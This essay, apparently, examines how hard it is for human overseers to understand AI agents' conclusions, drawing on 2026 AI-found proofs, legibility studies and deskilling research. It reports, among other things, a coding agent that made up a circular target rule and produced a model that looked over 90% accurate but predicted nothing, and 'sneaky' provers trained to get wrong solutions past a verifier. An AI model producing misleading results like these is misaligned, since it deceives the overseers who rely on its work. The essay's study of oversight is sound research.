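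They may do this because it helps readers. Items A to F in the valve explanation each support just one later item, so by Aryal's rule the agent should not state any of them separately. The explanation would then be slightly shorter, but the operator would get one unbroken derivation with no place to stop and check their understanding of how waves build.

### What the counts miss about a person

Description length is most useful as a lower limit. Apart from a constant that depends on the programming language, no wording can convey the agent's evidence x in fewer than K(x|y) bits, where y is everything the overseer knows. Proof length gives a similar limit for an overseer who insists on checking everything from their own starting points, though an overseer who trusts someone else's check can do with less. Logical depth is closer to the time an overseer would need to work out the justification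 with no help beyond the shortest possible hint. None of these measures includes the time it takes to learn a concept, and an agent can't write down y for a human overseer.

Formal length can also make an easy argument look hard. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow discusses a classic proof that relies on a computer being able to carry out a few simple operations quickly. He thought this so obvious that he left it out when he first presented the proof, but it is very complicated to formalise in Lean. The de Bruijn factor is the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human version, and Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) suggests that it is very large in theoretical computer science. According to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Anthropic's models recently proved the Generalized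 Riemann Hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. That length is a poor guide to how many new ideas a number theorist would have to learn.

A reader can also follow every step of a proof without understanding it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that as a new graduate student he spent many hours on an early manuscript of a famous proof, until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his adviser asked for the intuition instead, and he had none. He says he understood the result only years later, after he and a colleague wrote a different proof of it.

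His distance from the theorem, counted in steps, was already zero. An operator could be in the same position after agreeing to all seven items about the valve. If the wave then began arriving every 20 seconds instead of every 40, they might not know whether to close the valve sooner, later or not at all.

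## How long experts have needed to understand AI proofs

During 2026, AI systems solved many problems that mathematicians and computer scientists had worked on for years, and the experts then had to work out why the solutions were correct. Their experience is the best record so far of what happens when a capable AI gives its conclusions to people who already have most of the background.

Fortnow could check every line of a famous proof without understanding the idea behind it. To check a proof, a reader or a program such as Lean confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. Understanding is harder to define, but someone who understands a proof can at least say what its main idea is, why anyone would try it, and what else it might prove.

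### Quick to check, slower to explain

As a graduate student, the computer scientist Henry Yuen spent a couple of years on quantum parallel repetition. This is the question of how fast two players' chance of winning falls when they share quantum entanglement and have to win many copies of a game at once. In 2016 he proved one rate of decline and left open whether the true rate was much faster. An OpenAI model settled this in the summer of 2026, starting from where his paper had stopped.

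Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, guesses he might be able to check all the calculations in an afternoon. He would still not know why the approach made sense in the first place, or what else it could prove. He asked ChatGPT such questions for about an hour and found the answers frustrating. The proof also exists in Lean, but he writes that this gives him no understanding.

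The Jacobian conjecture is an even clearer example. It says that if a map uses polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another, and can be undone near every point, then it can be undone everywhere. On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three variables that the company's model Claude Fable had helped to find. Monash Lens, in *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*, describes the announcement as a very casual post on X.

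Anyone can check the counterexample with a short calculation. The map's Jacobian determinant equals −2 everywhere, and because it is never zero, the map can be undone near every point. But the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it can't be undone as a whole. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that verifications in Lean appeared the same day. The paper's own verification, in the proof checker Isabelle, has the same date.

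None of this explains where the map came from, a question the mathematician Terence Tao took up a day later in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. The determinant of a map this complicated could have more than 1,300 non-constant terms, all of which must cancel. Tao calls this a "massive miracle" and thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find such a map.

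The explanation starts with multiplying a linear polynomial, which has one root, by a quadratic, which has two. The product is a cubic with three roots. Any of the three could be the linear factor's root, so a typical cubic can come from three different pairs, and the multiplication can't be undone overall. But suppose you know the original pair, and the linear factor's root is separate from the other two. A small change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so you can still tell which one belongs to the linear factor. Once the scale of the two factors is fixed, the multiplication can be undone for cubics close to the original.

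The last step is to find a slice of these pairs that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao finds one by calculation but has no completely satisfactory geometric reason why it works. He had help from others' earlier geometric explanations of the example and from discussing it with an AI chatbot. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, takes a different approach and explains which combinations of variables appear in the map, but not their coefficients.

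### Weeks on the Unique Games Conjecture

Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002. It concerns systems of many equations of the form x − y = b, where only the remainder after division by some large number matters. The conjecture says that even when some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding values that satisfy just 1% is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for finding them would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

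On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 problems, including a proof of a conjecture with a Lean certificate. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. He quoted messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. She found the paper presenting the proof impossible to read without AI help. It cited earlier work without explaining how that work could apply despite known impossibility results. For one central component, she had to ask GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to piece together the basic guarantees from claims throughout the paper.

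In *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, posted on 30 October, Aaronson (2026) reports that Moshkovitz had spent essentially all her time on the proof for the previous few weeks. She had studied it with Khot, Johan Håstad, Dor Minzer, other colleagues and Astra, and by then probably understood it as well as anyone did.

Minzer's group was very well prepared. He had worked on related problems for seven years, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). In September, he and two graduate students rushed out a 95-page proof of a weaker result after hearing rumours about OpenAI's. They had finished the mathematics a few months earlier and were still writing it up, so human proofs in this field can also take a long time to put into readable form.

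Moshkovitz planned a two-hour talk for theoretical computer scientists who know the area. She set aside the first hour for background and the second for the new construction, with time only to sketch why part of it works. She sees the main innovation as a new code, a way of writing information with enough redundancy that spot checks can reveal errors. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) also attributes the advance to a new code and the random noise used to test it. With these, an existing theorem applies unchanged. Earlier researchers had proposed more complicated tests for the same purpose but couldn't fit them into a full proof. A prerequisite graph of the proof would have a few new items that depend on a great many old ones.

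According to Aaronson, the model used an average of about three hours of heavy computing for each problem it solved. The Unique Games proof may have taken much longer, and the average excludes failed attempts. OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems, so if every attempt took three hours, the total was 12,000 hours, or about 32 for each of the 372 results. If "a few weeks" means three 40-hour weeks, Moshkovitz alone spent about 120 hours on the Unique Games proof. An hour of heavy computing isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's work, so these figures only suggest that understanding took longer than discovery.

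### Results that people digested before release

Anthropic handled its results on 3SUM and shortest paths differently. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and many researchers had assumed that no method could bring the exponent below 2. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps, and a similar improvement for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. For a billion numbers, ignoring constant factors, the 3SUM method saves less than 2% of the steps. It matters because it refutes an assumption on which researchers had based many other results.

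Claude found the algorithm, and Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams then worked to understand, simplify, strengthen and extend it before publishing on 5 October. They don't say how long this took. The algorithm adapts a known method of multiplying matrices by skipping operations that contribute only to unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar ideas with other algebraic identities and failed. Claude's version uses an identity of Arnold Schönhage's whose structure makes it possible to skip these operations. The two were therefore probably only a few inferential steps from understanding the algorithm when they first read it.

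Alman and Vassilevska Williams listed the version of the problem with four or more numbers among their open questions. Six weeks later, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) published a different 3SUM algorithm in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* and extended the approach to any odd number of terms.

The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture has the clearest timeline. The theorem concerns low-degree polynomials that take yes-or-no inputs and give values between 0 and 1. It states that every such polynomial that isn't nearly constant has at least one input with a noticeable influence on it. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) describes running a non-public Anthropic model in a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence. The model wrote its first complete proof on the third day, and Lean then confirmed it.

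Four specialists who had published on the same question that year then studied the proof with the help of Anthropic's public models. Their explanation, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), has a long overview and a short proof, and gives up precision to show the main ideas. For a degree-10 polynomial with variance 0.1, ignoring constants, Turturean's version guarantees an influence of about 3 × 10⁻⁹, while the specialists' version guarantees only 10⁻²⁰, though both settle the conjecture.

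Even here, understanding isn't complete. One step uses a nonzero determinant to prove that a certain pairing of points exists, but doesn't show how to construct it. Turturean lists a direct construction as an open question.

The fastest case came in May, when an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) reports that five mathematicians published a short, digested version of the proof on the day of the announcement, though they had presumably seen the argument beforehand. They traced its crucial ideas to existing mathematics, so specialists in those areas would have had little to learn.

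| Result (2026) | Time to find | Checking | Understanding | Help used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distances, May | Not stated | Five mathematicians | Digested version on the day of release | Not stated |
| Jacobian conjecture, July | Not stated | Short calculation, and computer checks the same day | Explanation a day later, with one step still puzzling | Earlier geometric explanations and a chatbot |
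| Quantum parallel repetition, summer | Not stated | Lean, or perhaps an afternoon by hand | Not yet, on a first look | About an hour with ChatGPT |
| 3SUM and shortest paths, October | Not stated | Lean | Before release, duration not stated | Not stated |
| Unique Games, October | Average for the release about 3 hours of heavy computing | Lean | A few weeks | Leading specialists and GPT-6 Astra |
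| Aaronson–Ambainis, November | Third day of the run | Lean | Specialists' explanation the same month, duration not stated | Anthropic's public models |

The table has too many gaps to give a typical ratio between the time to find a proof and the time to understand it. The dates also show when people published rather than how many hours they worked. Moshkovitz was on sabbatical and could study one proof full-time, while Yuen was too busy to open the manuscript when it first arrived.

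People also chose these problems because they were famous and hard, so the AI's solutions probably contain more new ideas than an agent's reasons for an ordinary permission request. But the readers were among the best-prepared people in the world, unlike most overseers. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

### How much of the delay was bad writing

Yuen complains that the parallel repetition paper explains routine set-up at length but introduces its crucial step deep in the text, as if it were obvious. *Product Expansion of Random Codes via Analytic Techniques* (2026) describes a similar problem with one theorem that ChatGPT proved. The researchers found the original proof hard to understand and had to restructure and rewrite it.

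Moshkovitz had almost all the background and still couldn't read the Unique Games paper without help, so the writing was part of the problem. But the paper also contained a code that no human had seen before, and she would have needed some time to absorb even a clear account of it.

Her talk gives a rough way to separate the two. If specialists can follow the outline of the new construction in about an hour, much of her few weeks must have gone into working out what the paper should have explained. But most of the audience probably still couldn't use the new code in a proof of their own, so for a specialist with a good explanation, the real distance is probably more than an hour's work and less than a few weeks'. Other computer scientists would need the first hour of the talk too, and someone outside the field would need years of study.

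AI systems can write proofs well. *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes a test in which four AI systems attempted ten new research problems and experts refereed both the mathematics and the exposition. For seven of the problems, at least one system produced a solution that needed at most minor revisions.

Tao also warns that a proof can be too polished. When people write up a proof, they leave traces of their own difficulties, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation. These traces, which he calls natural friction, show readers where to slow down. AI-written text may present the routine and difficult steps as equally easy, which makes it pleasant to read but hard to learn from. Tao says he came to understand Jean Bourgain's way of thinking by struggling through Bourgain's papers as a young mathematician.

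This suggests that an agent could help its overseer by pointing out the difficult item. If it explained all seven items at the valve in equally smooth sentences, the operator would have no sign that the way small waves build up deserves more attention than the time between them. But the agent would need to know which item is difficult for a person, and that may not be the one that took the agent longest.

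Authors can also help by describing their false starts, but Tao finds current AI tools quite opaque about how they reach their results. Turturean's paper is a partial exception, because an appendix lists the order in which the model proposed its main statements and the order in which it proved them. For example, the model proposed the central inequality first but proved two other results before it. The appendix doesn't explain what led the model to any of these statements.

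### What remains after a proof is checked

Tao describes the path of a solved problem as five stages:

1. Someone, or an AI, finds a proof.
2. People or programs verify it.
3. Someone writes it up so that other mathematicians can follow it.
4. The community digests and accepts it, and begins to use it.
5. It becomes part of the standard theory, usually in a more general form and with a better proof.

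AI has sped up the first two stages far more than the others. *A Software Infrastructure Proposal for Mathematical Research with AI Agents* (Cosme Llópez, 2026) reports that agents took eleven days to write a version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean could check. Tao expects unread proofs to pile up at each later stage. If a team needed three weeks to understand each of OpenAI's 372 results, it would take more than 21 years to get through them all. Different teams can work at the same time, but each field has only a few people who could do this work.

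Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement matches what mathematicians meant. For ten results that OpenAI released in August, Kallel and El Louadi found that the proofs filled 20.6 megabytes, while the statements a person had to read filled only 55.6 kilobytes. But those statements used 218 definitions written for the purpose, and an expert would have to compare each one with its usual meaning. Cosme Llópez notes that some of OpenAI's October formalisations appear to prove less than the papers claim.

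Tao holds that a proof no human can properly explain is incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. He suggests publishing a result only if its authors could give a clear, expert-level talk about it. His main reason is that mathematics has goals besides true theorems, such as new techniques, trained students and a shared body of knowledge. Progress on one goal used to bring progress on the others. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* cites his observation that AI solutions often lead to fewer seminars and collaborations than human ones did, partly because the person who prompted the AI can't answer questions about the result.

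Aaronson mentions the alternative of leaving the understanding and application of new ideas to AI as well, though he would rather keep human understanding at the centre. There is some evidence for the alternative, since AI can already build on its own proofs without waiting for people to understand them. After its first proof, Turturean's model improved the result in two further rounds, well before the specialists' explanation appeared. In the original form of the conjecture, the guaranteed influence is the ratio of variance to degree, raised to some power, and a smaller power is better. The model reduced that power from 22 to 11 and then to 7.

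Whether this is acceptable depends on what the understanding is for. A theorem stays true even if no human understands it, and other AI systems can still use it. An overseer has to decide whether the agent should act, and a certificate covers only part of that decision. In the valve example, a program could certify that a ripple doubling every two minutes will reach 6.4 bar in 14 minutes. If the ripple doubled every three minutes, it would reach only about 1.3 bar. Both calculations are correct, so someone who understands pressure waves still has to judge which rate to expect.

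## Whether the number of steps grows with the AI's capability

Even leading specialists needed weeks to understand one of the AI proofs of 2026, which makes it tempting to assume that inferential distance grows as AI improves. Whether it does depends on which steps you count. People often confuse three numbers:

- the steps in the agent's own reasoning, meaning everything it works through before it reaches a conclusion
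- the steps in the explanation it gives
- the steps in the shortest explanation that would work for this listener

At the valve, the agent might simulate 10,000 pressure waves before it forecasts a burst, then explain the forecast to the operator in seven items. The shortest explanation that would work may have only five items, if the operator accepts records of bursts in other cities. An agent with more computing power might simulate a million waves, but both the explanation it gives and the shortest one that would work could stay the same length.

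Inferential distance is the length of the shortest explanation that would work. It depends on the conclusion and the listener, not on who explains it. So a more capable agent can't lengthen the distance between a given listener and a given conclusion. But it may explain that conclusion better or worse than a weaker agent would, and it may reach conclusions that the weaker agent would miss.

### Why the distance might grow or shrink

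The number of steps may grow because a more capable agent can follow longer chains of reasoning. An agent that can keep track of a thousand steps will reach some conclusions that no ten-step argument supports. It may also rely on patterns and ideas of its own that people have no names for. And it may write less down, because developers train reasoning models mainly to get the final answer right, which doesn't reward including steps that only a reader would need. The most capable recent models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning.

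However, a more capable agent can also look for a shorter argument once it has found a long one, and make better guesses about what its listener already knows. The language models that Steiner and Hochweber tested often misjudged what a student could learn next, so these guesses have plenty of room to improve. Many decisions also depend on only one or two facts, however capable the agent is. For example, a user whose agent plans to send report.csv to the auditor needs to know only that the file contains raw invoice rows.

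A more capable agent can also give the operator more time. The wave in the water main doubles every two minutes. Suppose the agent first notices it at 0.05 bar, 14 minutes before the burst. An agent that could detect the wave at 0.0125 bar, a quarter of that height, would notice it four minutes earlier. The operator would still lack seven items but would have 14 minutes to take them in instead of ten. But a wave this small is even easier to dismiss as sensor noise.

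Both sides can be right. Suppose an agent sends its overseer 100 requests a month and needs three steps to explain each one. A better agent explains the same requests in two steps each, but also finds 20 problems that the old one missed, which take 15 steps each to explain. The average rises from 3 steps to about 4.2, even though every original request is now easier to follow. An overseer who saw only the average would think the agent had become worse at explaining.

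### How much a weak model gains from a stronger model's reasoning

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, studied the reasoning that models write before they answer. They collected 84,396 of these reasoning traces by having twelve open models each attempt 7,033 problems: 5,000 competition mathematics problems, 448 graduate-level science questions and 1,585 logic puzzles from the American law school admission test.

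Their measure, transfer utility, shows how much a trace helps a weaker model to finish the same problem:

1. They take a trace that led to the right answer and split it into sentences.
2. They give a weak model the problem and the opening sentences of the trace, and let it complete the solution in up to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words).
3. They repeat this with longer and longer openings, adding three sentences at a time, and record whether the weak model gets the right answer.
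4. They average the success rate over the whole length of the trace, then over all the problems and over two weak models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B.

A trace would score 40% if the weak model always failed when given the first 60% or less of it and always succeeded when given more. To keep it fair, the comparison included only problems that all the strong models had solved.

A trace could score well by stating the answer in its first sentence, so a second score measures how evenly the weak model's first successes are spread along the traces. This score is the entropy of the positions of those successes, divided by the highest possible entropy. It is zero if the weak model always first succeeds at the same point, and 100% if first successes are equally common at every point.

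| Model | Accuracy | Rank for transfer utility | Rank for short traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 6 | 7 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 5 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 8 | 2 |
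| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

More accurate models tended to write reasoning that was less useful to weak models. The correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was −0.39, or −0.37 after controlling for trace length. The clearest exception was Kimi-K2-Thinking, which ranked third in accuracy and first in transfer utility.

The overall pattern is fragile. Roytburg and colleagues give a range of −0.42 to −0.36 for the correlation, which is far too narrow to reflect the uncertainty from having only 12 models. Their figure presumably draws on more detailed data than the overall ranks in the table, which give a correlation of only about −0.17. Without the two GPT-OSS models, the correlation between the ranks is +0.27. So the trend may reflect how OpenAI trained those two models more than it reflects capability.

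Comparisons between related models are also inconclusive. In the GPT-OSS, Gemma and Qwen3 pairs, the more accurate model ranks one or two places below the other for transfer utility. But DeepSeek-R1 ranks seven places above the smaller, slightly less accurate model trained on its traces.

Longer traces had higher transfer utility, with a correlation of 0.68, which undermines the idea that longer reasoning is harder to follow. The two most accurate models wrote fairly short traces. When a model spells out more steps, a weak reader has less to infer between them. Length doesn't explain the whole ranking, which stayed broadly similar after adjusting for it. The ranking also stayed similar when Roytburg and colleagues left out openings that already contained the answer, and when they switched between the two weak models.

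Weak models also acted as monitors, judging whether a trace had reached the right answer. On mathematics problems with planted errors, Phi-3-Mini's alarms were more often correct for models with high transfer utility. The correlation was 0.90, or 0.84 after controlling for length. The logic puzzles gave a similar result, but on the science questions the relationship disappeared after controlling for length. A weak reader can check a line of algebra from what is on the page, but spelling out the steps doesn't help it check a chemistry fact it has never learned.

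Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that these results concern weak models and that people may differ from them. They also acknowledge that they could study only open models, because the leading companies release summaries of their models' reasoning rather than the reasoning itself.

In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked 100 people to rate reasoning about questions that need only one or two facts from a passage. Each person saw one of four versions of the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's raw traces scored about 3.5 out of 5 for being easy to follow, compared with 4.5 for summaries of these traces and 4.3 for explanations written afterwards. Readers also found the raw traces much more demanding. Yet when Bhambri and colleagues trained four smaller models on the different versions, three of the models learned most from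 the raw traces.

DeepSeek-R1 ranked third for transfer utility, so reasoning that helps a weak model can still be hard for a person to follow. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the summaries and explanations, which shows that one system can reason in a form that works for it while a different one explains the reasoning. But the ratings measure only how clear the text seemed to readers, and a clear summary can omit the step that was wrong.

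### Training models to be easier to follow

In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train a model to write solutions that a weaker model, the verifier, could check. They trained the strong model to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and a "sneaky" version to write wrong solutions that it would accept. The method made solutions easier to check, but accuracy on school mathematics was 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. They called this loss the legibility tax.

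Later work suggests that the legibility tax came from training one model both to solve problems and to make its solutions checkable. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) train a solver only to be correct, then freeze it and train a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form the verifier can check, without changing the answer. Training rewards the translator for a convincing rewrite if the answer is right and penalizes it for one if the answer is wrong, so it learns not to make mistakes look persuasive.

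The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the translated solutions got 56.9%. Kim and Lee's version of the 2024 method got 22.3%. They suggest this version may have scored lower partly because it gave the model no chance to reason before writing its solution. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

Legibility can come with better accuracy. *Beyond Correctness* (Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward very like transfer utility. A model's reasoning is cut off at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through, and the model is rewarded if a smaller one can finish the problem correctly from there. This reward counts ten times as much as the reward for the model's own answer. On one set of mathematics problems, accuracy was 77.0% with this method, compared with 76.2% after ordinary training. On a harder competition, it was 14.8% compared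 with 11.6%.

Explaining also seems to be a separate skill from solving. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, gave a small model both the problem and its solution, and trained it only to explain how to get from one to the other. The reward rises if the explanation makes the correct solution more probable to a student model, and falls if any step is much less probable to the student, given only the problem and the earlier steps, than to the teacher. This penalty comes close to defining an inferential step, because it applies to anything the student couldn't have reached from what it already had.

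Students that learned from this teacher's explanations averaged 49.5% on three difficult tests, while students of the same size that learned from the edited reasoning of a far larger model averaged 46.6%. So the best problem-solver was not the best teacher. But these students trained on about 17,000 explanations, whereas an overseer has to follow a single explanation.

*R2IF* (2026) trains a small model to choose software functions and to give reasons that match its choices. This training raised human ratings of how understandable the model's reasoning was from 3.15 to 4.83 out of 5. Training with a simple right-or-wrong reward instead lowered them to 2.73, which supports the worry that training for correct answers alone makes reasoning harder to follow. Only eight people rated the reasoning, on five tasks each.

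Together, these experiments show that the legibility tax isn't inevitable. But they used small models, mostly on problems with known answers, so they don't establish that a frontier model could avoid the tax on a problem no human has solved.

### Whether explanations to a fixed observer must get worse

Li (2026) argues in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* that physics makes growth in the number of steps inevitable. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so an agent with a limited power supply can process only so much complexity in a single mental step. A superintelligence with far more power could treat as one step something that a person must break into many. If its strategy can't be broken up, people can check that the strategy worked but never know why. Li concludes that as predictions approach the best possible accuracy, "interpretability for a fixed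 observer must strictly decrease."

This doesn't follow, because the argument covers only strategies that can't be broken into smaller steps, and Li doesn't show that better systems must use such strategies. Predicting a fair coin toss is a simple counterexample to the general claim. The best possible prediction is that heads has a 50% chance, and anyone can understand it. A predictor that searched for patterns in past tosses would be less accurate and harder to explain.

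The physical limit is also far too high to matter. Li puts the human brain's power use at about 20 watts. At body temperature, the formula then allows about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, or more than 800 billion gigabytes. The seven valve items would take 22,400 bits at 400 characters each. The operator's difficulty comes from limited time, working memory and background knowledge, and the energy needed to erase bits explains none of these.

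Li's main evidence is move 37 by the program AlphaGo in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts at first thought the move was a mistake and later saw it as decisive. The move is a good example of a long inferential distance, but the experts' change of mind shows that people could cover at least part of it. Strong chess players have similarly learned some ideas from a later program, AlphaZero.

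A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. Some conclusions have no short explanation, and a more capable agent will probably reach more of them. None of these studies measures how often such conclusions come up in practical decisions.

### One agent with different overseers

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) compared different people using the same agent. Twenty professionals at a large technology company each had 30 minutes with a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 to build a model that predicts which employees will leave.

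The data didn't record who had left, and this was stated in the instructions. Working on its own, the agent made up a rule for deciding who counted as having left, then predicted the rule's results from the same information the rule used. The resulting model seemed to be over 90% accurate but had predicted nothing about real departures. Someone who didn't know why this is circular would think the result was excellent.

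Afterwards, the researchers asked what the model predicted, what information it used and whether it had this circular flaw. The eight people who reported the most data science experience averaged 51% on understanding, compared with 22% for the 12 novices. Five of the seven sessions that ended in understanding were by experts. Of the 15 people who built a model, 11 had the flaw in theirs, and none of them noticed it.

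Three of the eight experts scored zero, so expertise alone wasn't enough. One of them handed the whole job to a group of agents, didn't look at their intermediate work and ran out of time before reviewing the result. This person presumably had the concepts needed to spot the flaw but never saw the evidence. A novice, by contrast, spent the whole session asking the agent sensible questions but couldn't recall the details of the method afterwards, perhaps because even a good explanation can be too much to absorb in half an hour.

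People who stayed more involved understood more but finished less. The high-understanding group completed 30% of the required work on average, and the low-understanding group 76%. One expert understood everything and completed only 12.5%. An overseer with a deadline faces the same trade-off, and judging overseers by how much they complete will push them towards understanding less.

Reading carefully wasn't a reliable safeguard either. In a later exercise without AI, participants reviewed a flawed analysis. Most caught errors that were visible in the text, such as leaving out everyone who didn't use a certain tool, but almost nobody caught errors that required comparing a statement with the numbers behind it. An overseer may therefore understand an agent's explanation and still miss that the log doesn't support it.

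Ma and colleagues describe their findings as a source of hypotheses because they studied only 20 people on one task. The experts' scores also varied greatly. Still, the study shows how much the inferential distance to the same agent's work can differ between people, and nothing in it suggests that a large gap requires a more capable agent.

### When overseers lose practice

The distance can also grow because the overseer knows less than before. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece from July 2026, argues that people stay competent to oversee a system by doing the work themselves. A better system takes over more of that work, so its overseer gets less practice and becomes less able to catch its mistakes.

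The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of such loss, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in 2025. The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres and included only procedures done without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648.

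That is a fall of about a fifth, but the study compared two periods rather than randomly chosen groups of doctors, so differences between the patients or the seasons could explain some of it. According to The Hospitalist, the fall was greater at centres that had started with higher detection rates. The researchers took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected, but unusually high rates also tend to fall back towards the average by chance.

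*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no lasting loss of skill. The study followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share of procedures that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the rates before and after AI were not significantly different in either group.

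The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their procedures, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI is gone. That would do little to help an overseer who works with an agent every day, and so is in a position closer to that of the Polish doctors.

AI may also help people learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI had better results in later colonoscopies than those who trained without it, though the study included only six doctors. Spotting a growth on a screen is also a visual skill, and people may lose it at a different rate from the concepts needed to follow an argument.

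In the valve example, the number of steps would grow if the overseer fell out of practice, even if the agent never changed. A hydraulic engineer who hasn't read the log lacks four of the seven items. If the engineer leaves the network to the agent for years and forgets how small waves build into large ones, they lack five. If they also forget how waves arise and reflect, they lack all seven, as the duty operator does.

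The World Economic Forum piece recommends regular practice without AI, much as pilots have to fly without the autopilot. The engineer might only need to work through a few old pressure logs by hand every month. Such drills can preserve only knowledge people already have, so they wouldn't help with a conclusion that rests on an idea no human has learned.

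## Conclusions that need new concepts rather than more steps

An explanation can include every step and still fail if the listener understands its words in an older sense. Adding steps then gives the listener more sentences to misread. So far, the duty operator has lacked ideas about pressure waves but has not held a wrong idea in their place. Suppose instead that the operator thinks of pressure as a level, like the depth of water in a tank. In this view, pressure is the same all along the pipe and rises when water has nowhere to go.

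This operator takes the agent's explanation as support for the opposite conclusion. The operator agrees with the agent that high pressure threatens the main, because high pressure bursts pipes. When the agent adds item A, that stopping a flow raises the pressure, the operator sees a reason to leave the valve open.

Suppose the main normally runs at 5 bar, bursts at about 11 bar, and would settle at 5.5 bar with the district shut off. To the operator, closing the valve cuts off a district and raises the pressure slightly, from 5 bar to 5.5 bar. The agent expects a surge of 6.4 bar if the valve stays open, which would take the pressure to 11.4 bar. It expects 5.5 bar if the valve closes slowly, because the waves will no longer return in step. Both do the arithmetic correctly, but by "pressure" the operator means the steady pressure, while the agent includes the surge.

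### How "planets travel around the sun" can sound absurd

The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn called theories that lack a common language "incommensurable", a mathematical term for lengths with no common measure, such as the side and diagonal of a square. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, Kuhn recalls that he and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend both arrived at the term through problems in interpreting scientific texts. As a graduate student, Kuhn had found passages of Aristotle's physics nonsensical. The passages made sense once he realised that the word translated as "motion" also covered changes such as growth, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*.

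Kuhn (1990), in *The Road Since Structure*, gives the example "planets travel around the sun". In Ptolemy's astronomy, which puts the earth at the centre, the sun is a planet and the earth isn't. Copernicus reversed this. A follower of Ptolemy who reads the sentence in the old sense takes it to mean, among other things, that the sun travels around itself. If the Copernican adds that the earth is a planet, this sounds like a misuse of the word. Further sentences about planets won't help while the reader keeps the old meaning of "planet".

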